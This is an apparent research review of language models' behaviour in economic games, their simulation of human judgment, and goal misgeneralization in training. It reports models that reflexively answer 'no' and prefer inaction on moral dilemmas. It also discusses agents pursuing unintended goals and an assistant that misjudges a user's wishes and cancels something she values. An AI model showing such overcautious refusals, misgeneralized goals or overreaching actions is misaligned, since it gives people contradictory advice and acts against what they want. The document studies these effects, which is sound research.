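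Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, found what they call a collapse of trust in the newer OpenAI models of the time. Models played ten rounds of the trust game as the sender, with $10 to send or keep in each round. The money sent was tripled, and the receiver, a program, always returned the same share of it (none, half or all). The prompt told the sender how many rounds remained and how much the receiver had returned on average so far, and instructed it to maximise profit, be helpful or seek risk.

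Li and colleagues told o1-mini and o3-mini to maximise profit, but both sent little or nothing, even when the receiver would have returned everything. Always sending everything to this receiver leaves the sender with $300, while never sending anything leaves $100. On average, o1-mini got 33 percent of the possible profit and o3-mini 40 percent, compared with 65 percent for the older GPT-3.5-turbo and 75 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

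The reasoning models had the goal the researchers gave them but were bad at achieving it. In one transcript, o1-mini called the game one-shot and concluded that the receiver would keep everything. DeepSeek-R1 began with the same argument, then considered sending a small amount to see how much the receiver would return. A model trying to make money should test the receiver this way when nine more rounds remain.

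When told to be helpful, o1-mini got 79 percent of the possible profit from the same receiver, and o3-mini got 96 percent. The collapse therefore came from combining a profit goal with a mistaken analysis of the game, and it isn't good evidence that newer models had lost a preference for trusting people.

### Comparison with human groups

Bin Tareaf compared 12 open models with human averages and set in advance how close a model had to be to count as a match. In the ultimatum game, a model's average offer had to be statistically within 5 percentage points of the human average of 40 percent. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched. The others offered between 20 and 60 percent. None of the 12 matched people's giving in the dictator game.

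In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, human cooperation rates range from 20 to 50 percent across studies. Ten models cooperated more often than that, and two almost never cooperated. The one model with reasoning training, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, cooperated in 73 percent of rounds.

In the public goods game, eight of the 11 models with enough data began at about the human level, but none ended there. People contribute less as the game goes on, but only one model did. Seven contributed more by the end and three didn't change. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions also stayed level or rose in Qwen 2.5 models of every size tested, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. These models didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last.

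People's contributions probably fall because they see others contributing less than they do and reduce their own. Bin Tareaf ran a simple program that contributes more when others do, and its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent, much as people's do. A model that contributes everything in every round may not be responding to the other players at all, though it may look kinder than a person.

One of Bin Tareaf's experiments distinguishes a preference from a remembered answer. He gave responders in the ultimatum game a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Refusing earned a responder nothing in one version and 40 points in the other, where a responder maximizing its points should refuse any offer below 40.

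Only the small version of DeepSeek-R1 set its threshold there. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it more. Its threshold is close to the one researchers usually report for people, about a third, so it was probably repeating the human result from its training data. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 when refusing would have earned it 40. The second version shows that Qwen3-8B wasn't responding to its payoff at all, so its acceptance of 10 points in the ordinary game isn't evidence that it cared only about its own payoff.

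All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so their failures may not carry over to the largest models.

### Whether models are drifting towards *homo economicus*

In these experiments, cooperation fell sharply in OpenAI's smallest models and rose sharply in Google's Flash models, both within a few generations, while Anthropic's larger models stayed at about 70 percent. If greater capability made models selfish, cooperation should have fallen in all three. The differences between companies suggest that the details of training matter more than capability, though Affonso's data can't show which details.

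There is better evidence for the narrower claim that reasoning training made several models from 2024 and early 2025 less cooperative. Li and Shirado found this effect in three companies' models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found it in OpenAI's models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. These experiments also don't show whether the effect has continued to grow, because the newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, and Affonso didn't compare them with and without reasoning.

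Even where cooperation fell, the models often didn't behave like *homo economicus*. A rational, self-interested player would have sent money to a receiver once it learned that the receiver returned everything, and would have cooperated with tit-for-tat for most of the game. Models that don't do this have adopted the prediction of selfish play as a rule, without the skill at pursuing their interests that is supposed to lead to it.

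### Values, instructions or a role

Economists treat a choice as evidence of what someone values partly because the choice costs them something. A person who refuses a dollar in an ultimatum game usually goes home with a dollar less. When a language model refuses a dollar in that game, or gives away half its money in the dictator game, it has no real money at stake, so this reason for treating choices as evidence of values doesn't apply.

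A model may also treat the task as an exercise in scoring points. People who would never cheat a relative in business will bankrupt one at Monopoly because they understand that this is the aim of the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal in their prompts, so each model had to supply one, and a reasoning model trained on exercises with a correct answer might well choose the highest payoff. Its low contributions would then reflect how it interpreted the instructions and tell us little about how it treats people elsewhere.

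Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. Telling a chatbot to play as a selfish or unselfish person changed behaviour more than switching to another chatbot or another version of the game did.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds of offers. The models almost always chose a strategy that fit the description, but the greedy and selfless players ended up with more even splits than the researchers expected of such people. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences keeps models from going to extremes. If so, a model keeps some of its usual character when it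 takes on another role.

Much of the cooperation may come from that usual character. In Teo's experiment, base models contributed less in the first round than versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. This would help explain why so many conversational models are more generous than people, since they play as a helpful assistant, and helpful assistants share.

Behavior that comes from a value should at least persist when details irrelevant to that value change. When Bin Tareaf listed the two options of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. An instruction to think step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. Neither change altered the payoffs or said anything about the other player, so the original cooperation probably didn't come from a settled concern for that player. Anthropic's larger models more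 plausibly have such a concern, since four of them had almost the same cooperation rate across ten games. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in his prompts but didn't do so at scale, so his data don't show whether that rate would hold under those changes.

Evidence from choices with real consequences would be more convincing, but those choices are also hard to interpret when a model acts for someone else. Affonso is interested in these games because companies have begun to let models buy and negotiate on people's behalf. Suppose a model is selling a client's car and receives an insultingly low offer when there are no other buyers. If it refuses, the client loses money because of the model's sense of fairness. If it accepts, it may not care about fairness at all, or it may care about the client and think that he should decide whether to turn down money.

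## How faithfully language models simulate human judgment

To sell the client's car well, a model also has to predict how buyers will react to offers, including buyers who would walk away from a good deal because they felt insulted. This is a different ability from reasoning well. A student may solve the cab problem and wrongly expect everyone else to solve it too, while someone who gets it wrong may predict other people quite well. So a model that stops making a human mistake may or may not still predict that people will make it.

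### Turing Experiments

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for one person. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed a harder test called a Turing Experiment, in which a model simulates a sample of participants in a study. They wrote each study as a document about a named participant, such as Ms. Huang, and had the model fill in what she did. They varied the title and surname to create different participants. They adjusted the wording until the model gave usable answers, without checking at that stage whether the answers matched people's.

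In the first three experiments, the largest of five OpenAI models reproduced the main finding from studies of people. Its simulated players in a $10 ultimatum game nearly always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing, while the size of the offer had little effect on the smaller models' players. Its simulated readers had trouble with "garden path" sentences such as "The old man the boat", which are grammatical but easy to misread. The third experiment copied Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter tells participants to give someone stronger and stronger electric shocks. Seventy-five of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. With so few real participants, that gap could easily be chance.

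The models' training data almost certainly included these famous studies, so the researchers also tested the models on new garden path sentences and a new obedience scenario. They had no such check for the ultimatum game. In that game, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, but simulated women accepted $2 from a man only about 20 percent of the time. Human studies disagree about gender differences in this game, so the model may have been reproducing a stereotype.

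The fourth experiment tested the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess a quantity, their errors partly cancel, so the median guess can be close to the truth even if most individual guesses aren't. Aher and colleagues used ten general-knowledge questions, five of them from an earlier study of 52 people. This time the newer models did worse. On every question, most of the people simulated by one of them gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 degrees Celsius for the melting point of aluminium. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had the same problem, which the researchers called the hyper-accuracy distortion.

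It also appeared in a story GPT-4 wrote about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. The girl divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days.

Aher and colleagues suspected that alignment training, the fine-tuning that makes models more helpful and truthful, made the simulated answers too accurate, because earlier models didn't seem to have the problem. That is a reasonable guess, but newer models also know more, and a model can't give every simulated person the right melting point unless it knows it. The training text may also contribute. People who write down the melting point of aluminium have usually looked it up, while people in the laboratory had to guess. Even without fine-tuning, a model that predicted text perfectly could therefore give more accurate answers than those people did.

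### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models simulate people in general, which a few experiments can't show. It combines 20 datasets of answers from people in more than 130 countries to multiple-choice questions about opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, gambles and general knowledge. A model has to predict what share of a described group chose each option.

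The score compares the model's error with the error of a guess that gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of the even guess)

The error is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Suppose 70 percent of people choose the first of two options and 30 percent the second. The even guess is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60 and 40 is off by 10, so it scores 50. A model that predicts 90 and 10 is off by 20 and scores 0, even though it knows which option is more popular. (In practice, the researchers average the even guess's error over each dataset, because otherwise they would have to divide by zero when people split evenly.)

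Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, since scores rose fairly steadily with model size within each family.

The best models predicted answers to ordinary opinion surveys well, but were worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. They did worst on Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and ratings of jokes, where they were often less accurate than a guess that answers were split evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues think alignment training may stop models from simulating views that it discourages. That explanation is plausible for Machiavellianism but less so for jokes, since people's taste in jokes varies so much.

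Models also predicted particular groups less accurately than the general population, at least on questions where groups differ a lot. The score fell by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but by only about 1 point for men or women.

Reasoning for longer made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation leads a model to predict answers that are too rational, because people mostly answer by quick rules of thumb.

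Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but the difference makes sense if predicting people depends more on knowing about them than on solving problems. It also suggests that a model can get better at both reasoning and predicting people's mistakes if it learns about people as well as mathematics.

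### How simulated people become too similar

SimBench also partly tests the suspicion about alignment training, because Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and fine-tuning made predictions worse on the questions that divided people most. The researchers estimate that following instructions better raised the score by about 6.5 points overall, while less varied predictions lowered it by about 1.7.

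The usual method of training on human feedback could turn a mild preference among raters into the near elimination of the other answer. It rewards answers that raters like but penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If training fully optimises this objective, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a base model says 60 percent of the time that it would take a pay cut to work from home and 40 percent of the time that it wouldn't. If raters' scores give the first answer a reward one point higher and β is 0.5, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so the model gives the first answer 92 percent of the time.

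But the SimBench comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities they gave each option, while the fine-tuned models had to write percentages, so training wasn't the only difference. And no base model scored above 16 overall. If their predictions were often close to an even spread, the models would automatically do well on questions where people split evenly and badly where people agree. Fine-tuning probably makes simulated people more alike, but this comparison doesn't show that it makes them too accurate, because a model could be just as confident that everybody will give the same wrong answer.

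*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also found a loss of variation in newer models. One test used an earlier field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between standard office work and a more flexible arrangement at different wages. As the flexible job's relative pay rose, the share of applicants who chose it rose gradually, because some valued flexibility more than others. The language models tended to switch from one job to the other all at once. An employer who relied on them might get the wage that the typical applicant would accept for the flexible job roughly right, but would wrongly expect a slightly lower wage to put off nearly everyone.

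### Expecting people to be too rational

A simulation can also get the typical person wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles. They used 9,831 problems from a collection in which at least 15 people had answered each one.

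People's choices correlated at 0.48 with a rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict those choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the same rule, but only at 0.61 with what people actually chose. Results were similar when GPT-4o made the choices itself, so it seems to have predicted that other people would choose much as it would.

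Some of this "rationality" is really indifference to risk, but the predictions are wrong either way, because people didn't choose like that.

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. Without it, the predictions were much less rational but matched people's choices even less well, with a correlation of 0.48. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions, also without reasoning, sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. Asking GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys worked better, giving predictions that were less rational and closer to what the humans had done.

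People make a similar mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they actually were. But they didn't have people predict others' choices on the gambles in their own study, so it doesn't show whether the models overestimated human rationality more than people would.

Results are more mixed for number-guessing games, in which the guess closest to some fraction of the average wins. If the target is half the average and a player expects an average of 50, she should guess about 25. If she expects the others to reason the same way, she should guess lower. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of this game, 50 times each, against opponents described in the prompt. They conclude that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human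 players do.

Dividing each average guess by the fraction gives a rough idea of what average the player expected. In two of the games, the opponents were 17 students, and the results were:

| Player | Guess when the target is half the average | Average this implies | Guess when the target is two-thirds | Average this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real students | 27.1 | 54 | 36.7 | 55 |
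| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41 | 22.0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 39 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 25 | 16.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 18 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

All five models predicted lower numbers than the students predicted for one another. The students' actual averages were 27 and 37, so they had badly underrated one another's strategic reasoning. The two GPT models also underrated the students in the first game, while Claude was nearly right. All five models overrated them in the second game. Llama's guesses would suit a game in which every player was a game theorist and expected the others to be game theorists too.

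The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that took this literally and imitated a typical student should have guessed 27 in the first game, while a model trying to win should have guessed about 13.5. We can't tell which the models were trying to do, so a guess below the human average could mean that a model simulated a student poorly or that it played well.

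All five models adjusted to their opponents, guessing lower against people who had scored well on a test of cognitive reflection than against people who had scored badly. With only two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose, yet none of the models' explanations included this point. A model can evidently expect a lot of other people's reasoning even when its own is flawed.

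Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, also collected numerical guesses from models that were told they were facing humans, other AI models or models like themselves. The conclusion in the title is compatible with models overestimating people, because a model can rate people as less rational than itself and still rate them as more rational than they are.

### Attempts to make simulations more human

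The most direct fix is to train a model on what people did in experiments. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, which they made by fine-tuning Llama models on Psych-101, a large collection of data from psychology experiments. When Hu and colleagues tested Centaur on SimBench, it did better than its base model but scored only 8.5, while an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 16.6. The instruction-tuned version was better at predicting consensus, though Centaur was better at preserving disagreement between people. Many SimBench questions are unlike the experiments in Psych-101, so the low score shows that Centaur's training didn't generalize well, not that Centaur is bad at predicting people in the kind of experiment it learned from.

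Another approach is to tell the model more about the person it is simulating. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, for example, used interviews to simulate about 1,000 people. A long interview might reveal things that a name and an age can't. But Na, Zhu and colleagues found in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) that longer descriptions aren't necessarily better.

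The researchers used public goods games, bargaining games and games in which players request sums of money. One model read the records of earlier participants and scored each participant from 0 to 10 on traits that might matter. A second model used those scores to simulate games with new rules, and the researchers compared the results with the behaviour of new participants. A profile containing only the most useful trait gave better predictions than no profile or a general-purpose invented persona, and adding more traits did not clearly improve them. Some traits made the predictions worse, as did some profiles from one type of game when used to simulate another.

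This suggests that a description helps if it contains the right fact for the situation, and that researchers have to find that fact by testing. But Na and colleagues compared whole groups, so their results don't show whether a long interview would help a model predict the person who gave it.

A third possibility is to use a different kind of model. The decision models that Saxena and colleagues tested take a written description of a situation and a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. They compared ten of these models with eight language models on the call-centre choices, a survey about household spending and several economic games. In all three settings, the four decision models that score highest on general tests of decision-making came closer than the language models to the spread of human answers. In the spending survey, most of the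 language models matched real households' answers less closely than an even spread over the seven possible answers would have.

The language models were better at giving the typical human answer in the games, though. Saxena and colleagues measured this by the chance that a model's answer was more common among people than a randomly chosen person's answer. A model can score very high by always giving the most common answer, and several language models scored higher than people did. The decision models' broader spread of answers lowered their scores.

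Developers didn't build these decision models to imitate people, though Saxena and colleagues propose fine-tuning them on human choices as a next step. Part of the decision models' advantage may come from reporting probabilities directly, whereas the researchers had to reconstruct a language model's probabilities in the games from 50 separate answers. The decision models also don't reproduce every human failing. In the original call-centre study, an estimated 25 to 30 percent of applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random. The estimate was below 10 percent for nearly all the models of both kinds, and the researchers corrected for inattention before comparing them with people. Predicting how many applicants will choose a given option would require adding that inattention back in.

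### Misreading an unused subscription

An assistant with good values can still harm someone if it misunderstands how people behave. It has to work out what that person wants, and much of its evidence is what they do. The same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and mistakes, so its conclusion depends on which mistakes it expects people to make.

Liu and colleagues also tested this kind of inference by showing models choices between sets of sweets and asking which choices were stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets for it, for instance, is stronger evidence than giving up one. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, ranked the choices almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.97. Both rankings were close to those of a formula that assumes people choose nearly rationally. That assumption is sensible for someone picking sweets, but it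 can be badly wrong when a person hasn't really made a choice.

Suppose a woman pays $40 a month for an online language course and hasn't opened it for six months. She asks an assistant to cut her spending by dropping whatever she values least. Because she hasn't used the course, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that she still wants it. It then considers that she has kept paying.

If she does want the course, she will certainly have kept it. If she doesn't, everything depends on how quickly people cancel things they don't want. An assistant that expects people to be nearly rational might put the chance of cancelling at 50 percent a month, allowing for a few busy weeks. The chance that she would have left an unwanted course running for six months is then 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent, and by Bayes' law the probability that she wants it is

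0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁶) ≈ 0.94

An assistant that knows how easily people forget or put off such things might put the chance of cancelling at 10 percent a month. It would calculate

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.32

Both assistants want to help her, and both did the arithmetic correctly. But the first is confident that the course is worth at least $40 a month to her. To save money, it might cancel a $15 film service that she uses every weekend, because the price she pays shows only that the service is worth at least $15 to her. Making this assistant care more about her wouldn't help, since it already believes it is protecting something she values.

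The second assistant isn't sure, so it has a reason to ask her. It could also make the opposite mistake of treating every unused subscription as forgotten. She may pay for a local newspaper she never reads because she wants to keep it in business. Watching her payments can't show which subscriptions she has forgotten and which she wants to keep, although research on how often people forget subscriptions would give the assistant a better initial guess.

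People might not notice the first assistant's mistake, because they tend to make the same inference. If it explained that the woman must value her language course since she has kept paying for it, a reviewer could easily be convinced. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to meet people's expectations of rational behaviour and another to simulate how people really behave. The woman needs one assistant that can do both, because it should never forget a payment itself but should expect her to.

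A system that accurately predicts this about her won't necessarily use the prediction for her benefit. The company that sells the course could use it to choose a renewal date she is likely to miss.

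## Training studies and whether lost bias is misgeneralization

An assistant that never overlooks a payment lacks a failing common in the people whose writing it learned from. That may be a fault, which could be called misgeneralization, if its developers wanted it to reproduce what people write, but it's what they hoped for if they wanted a reliable assistant. The term "misgeneralization" has a fairly exact meaning in machine learning, and it fits some lost biases much better than others.

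### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only way to score. In training, it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

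Goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but scores badly because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. In their coin game, the reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same points in training, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. An agent that scored badly because it kept falling into pits would only have lost its skill. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

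Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system. They added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a prompt or a little fine-tuning would quickly get it to do the task well. The system only has to behave as though it were doing some other task well, and it doesn't need desires or an internal representation of a goal.

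In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and learned to follow the bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe that it was losing points. They also gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

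### What the training was for

People's writing is often a good guide to the truth, as the expert was to the spheres. If developers want the truth but their model still copies people's errors, the model is making the same mistake as the agent that followed the wrong bot. So a model may have misgeneralized whether it keeps a bias or loses one.

Whether a lost bias is misgeneralization depends on what training rewarded. If training rewarded only matching human text, as pretraining does, then a model that writes 41 percent for the cab problem, where an ordinary person would have written 80, has failed at its task. The failure is misgeneralization if a prompt describing the writer would have produced the human answer, but if nothing would have, the model lacks the skill.

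If training instead rewarded true answers, a model that can work out 41 percent and still answers 80 percent has failed.

Developers may also train a model first to match text and later to give correct answers, as they do with reasoning models. If that model drops the mistake, it has learned the later objective, so it has not misgeneralized.

This three-way test gives different results for base-rate neglect and for refusing one dollar out of ten:

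| What training rewarded | The model answers 41 percent | The model accepts the dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching human text | A failure, if the writer is an ordinary person | A failure, if the writer is someone who would refuse |
| True answers | A success | Neither, since no fact settles what to do |
| Matching text, then correct answers to exercises | A success by the later objective | Possibly misgeneralization |

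The bottom right-hand entry is the worrying one. Mathematics exercises are compatible with at least two goals, "give the right answer where there is one" and "choose the larger number". If the model learned to choose the larger number, it will do well on the exercises and then take the dollar, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

But calling this misgeneralization assumes that the developers wanted the model to refuse, and they may never have considered the question. In a similar case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem about 89 percent of the time. They call this misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines, and nothing in the training shows whether it was.

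A model can also end up with an unwanted goal by learning exactly what training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective doesn't capture what the developers wanted. If a rater marks down an answer of 41 percent because she believes the right answer is 80 percent, the objective is misspecified, and a model that learns from her to answer 80 percent has generalized correctly.

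### Biases that appear after fine-tuning

The three-way test would be easier to apply if we knew at which stage of training a bias appears or disappears. An early attempt to find out, *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with fine-tuned versions on three human biases. One of them, the certainty effect, involves two choices:

| | Larger prize | Smaller prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
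| Second choice | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

Many people choose the larger prize in the first choice and the smaller one in the second. But the second choice only multiplies both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory a person should prefer the same prize both times, whatever their attitude to risk. The researchers scored each model by how much more often it chose the smaller prize when that prize was certain than when it wasn't. A score of 0 means certainty made no difference.

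The score was 0.00 for a base model from the GPT-3 family, 0.24 for a version fine-tuned on instructions, and 0.67 for one also trained on human feedback. OpenAI hasn't published all the differences between these versions. The score for the open model Mistral-7B rose from 0.03 to 0.29. In the GPT-3 family, the versions that judged logical arguments better were also more swayed by whether the conclusion was believable.

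A low bias score doesn't mean that a base model is rational. When choosing among products in one test, the GPT-3 base model nearly always picked the last one listed. To help base models understand the task, the researchers showed them a few unrelated questions in the same format. Most of the base models' scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what its fine-tuned version had scored without examples. In that model at least, fine-tuning may have brought out a bias that was already there.

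Itzhak and colleagues later exchanged fine-tuning data between OLMo and T5, and their results complicate the idea that fine-tuning simply makes models more human. After its original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.17 on the certainty effect and 0.50 on one measure of belief bias. OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, so it departed from consistency in the opposite direction from people. After the exchange, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores, and most built on T5 still had positive ones.

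They found a similar pattern in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, but the models formed only loose groups. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the models fall into groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Some biases also changed a lot with the random seed.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases originate in pretraining, but OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the experiment can't show that human mistakes in the text were responsible. Both models learned from text that people wrote, yet one of them ended up with two human biases reversed. So knowing what a stage of training rewarded isn't enough to predict which biases a model will have afterwards. Langosco and colleagues expected something similar for goals, because which of two goals an agent acquires depends partly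 on which is easier for its kind of network to learn.

### Moral choices and the habit of saying no

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate a human tendency on moral questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chatbot version of Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. On the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household should save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people on these.

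404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures that make the models' altruism look less impressive. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job one hates because it helps others. A test that reported only the average would have made the models look more altruistic than people, even though all of the difference came from dilemmas in which the altruistic option was to change nothing.

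The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. A model might say no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and say no again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Changing the question in this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. People may value some reluctance to cause harm by acting, as with the surgeon and his five patients, but nobody could value giving contradictory advice about whether to help a roommate.

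To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The base model didn't, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The base model may simply have answered more or less at random. That explanation is less likely for Centaur, because it had been trained to answer as participants do. The comparison covers only one family of models.

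The results of moral tests can also depend on formatting. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and they reject earlier conclusions about models' moral views for this reason. Their finding casts some doubt on the exact size of the preference for inaction, but it makes the bias toward answering "no" more plausible, since that bias is also a sensitivity to the form of the question. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

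Dolan quotes Maier's view that the company and its users caused these biases by rewarding what they considered good behaviour in a chatbot. That could have happened in two ways, and we'd need the raters' scores to know which. If raters preferred the cautious "no" to both versions of the roommate question, the reward was misspecified. If they rewarded "no" only when a request was harmful, and the model extended that refusal to the roommate question, the model misgeneralized.

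### Human errors that developers want gone

Nobody wants a model to repeat the common misconception that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models of the time on questions that some people get wrong because of such misconceptions. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, and on multiple-choice questions most models did worse than chance.

*TruthfulQA* distinguishes imitative falsehoods, which training rewards because people often write them, from errors caused by weaknesses in the model, such as trouble with an unusual sentence. Paraphrasing the questions gave no sign that their wording was the main problem. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classes the *TruthfulQA* result as "unwanted imitation". Users may not have wanted the imitation, but log loss rewarded it, so the larger models were better at what they were trained to do and, by the three-way test, hadn't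 misgeneralized. Fixing the problem required a different objective, and *TruthfulQA* suggested fine-tuning for truthfulness instead of simply building larger models.

Fine-tuning on human judgments works less well if people can't judge the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this problem by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and training a strong model, the student, only on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor could make up a substantial part of the difference between them. For example, if the supervisor were right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 90 percent if trained on correct answers, a student that reached 78 percent would have made up 18 of the 30 points.

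The 2023 researchers also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on new questions. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If the two agree more often than that, the student must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

How many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies depends on what kind they are. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 percent of the time. If its errors are random, the student can't predict them from the questions. With enough examples, the student's best guess is the right answer every time, so it scores 100 percent and agrees with the supervisor on 70 percent of the questions. But if the supervisor is wrong on exactly the questions where a base rate matters, the student can learn to recognise those questions and give the wrong answer too. It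 then scores 70 percent and always agrees with the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found this pattern in artificial tests. When the errors were very easy to simulate, the student hardly improved on its supervisor.

Biases are systematic errors, so they are easy for a model to copy. A strong model that learns from human judgments should lose people's random slips but may well keep their biases. Weak-to-strong generalization is therefore a poor explanation for a model's recovery from base-rate neglect, unless the model already had a better method and its training ended too early to replace it.

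Researchers still disagree about why students don't simply copy their teachers. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, most explanations rely on some advantage the student has, such as greater capacity, a penalty that discourages it from fitting every label, or training that stops before it absorbs all the teacher's errors. The paper also studies a student of exactly the same kind as its teacher, and examines how much the result depends on the number of examples the teacher labels.

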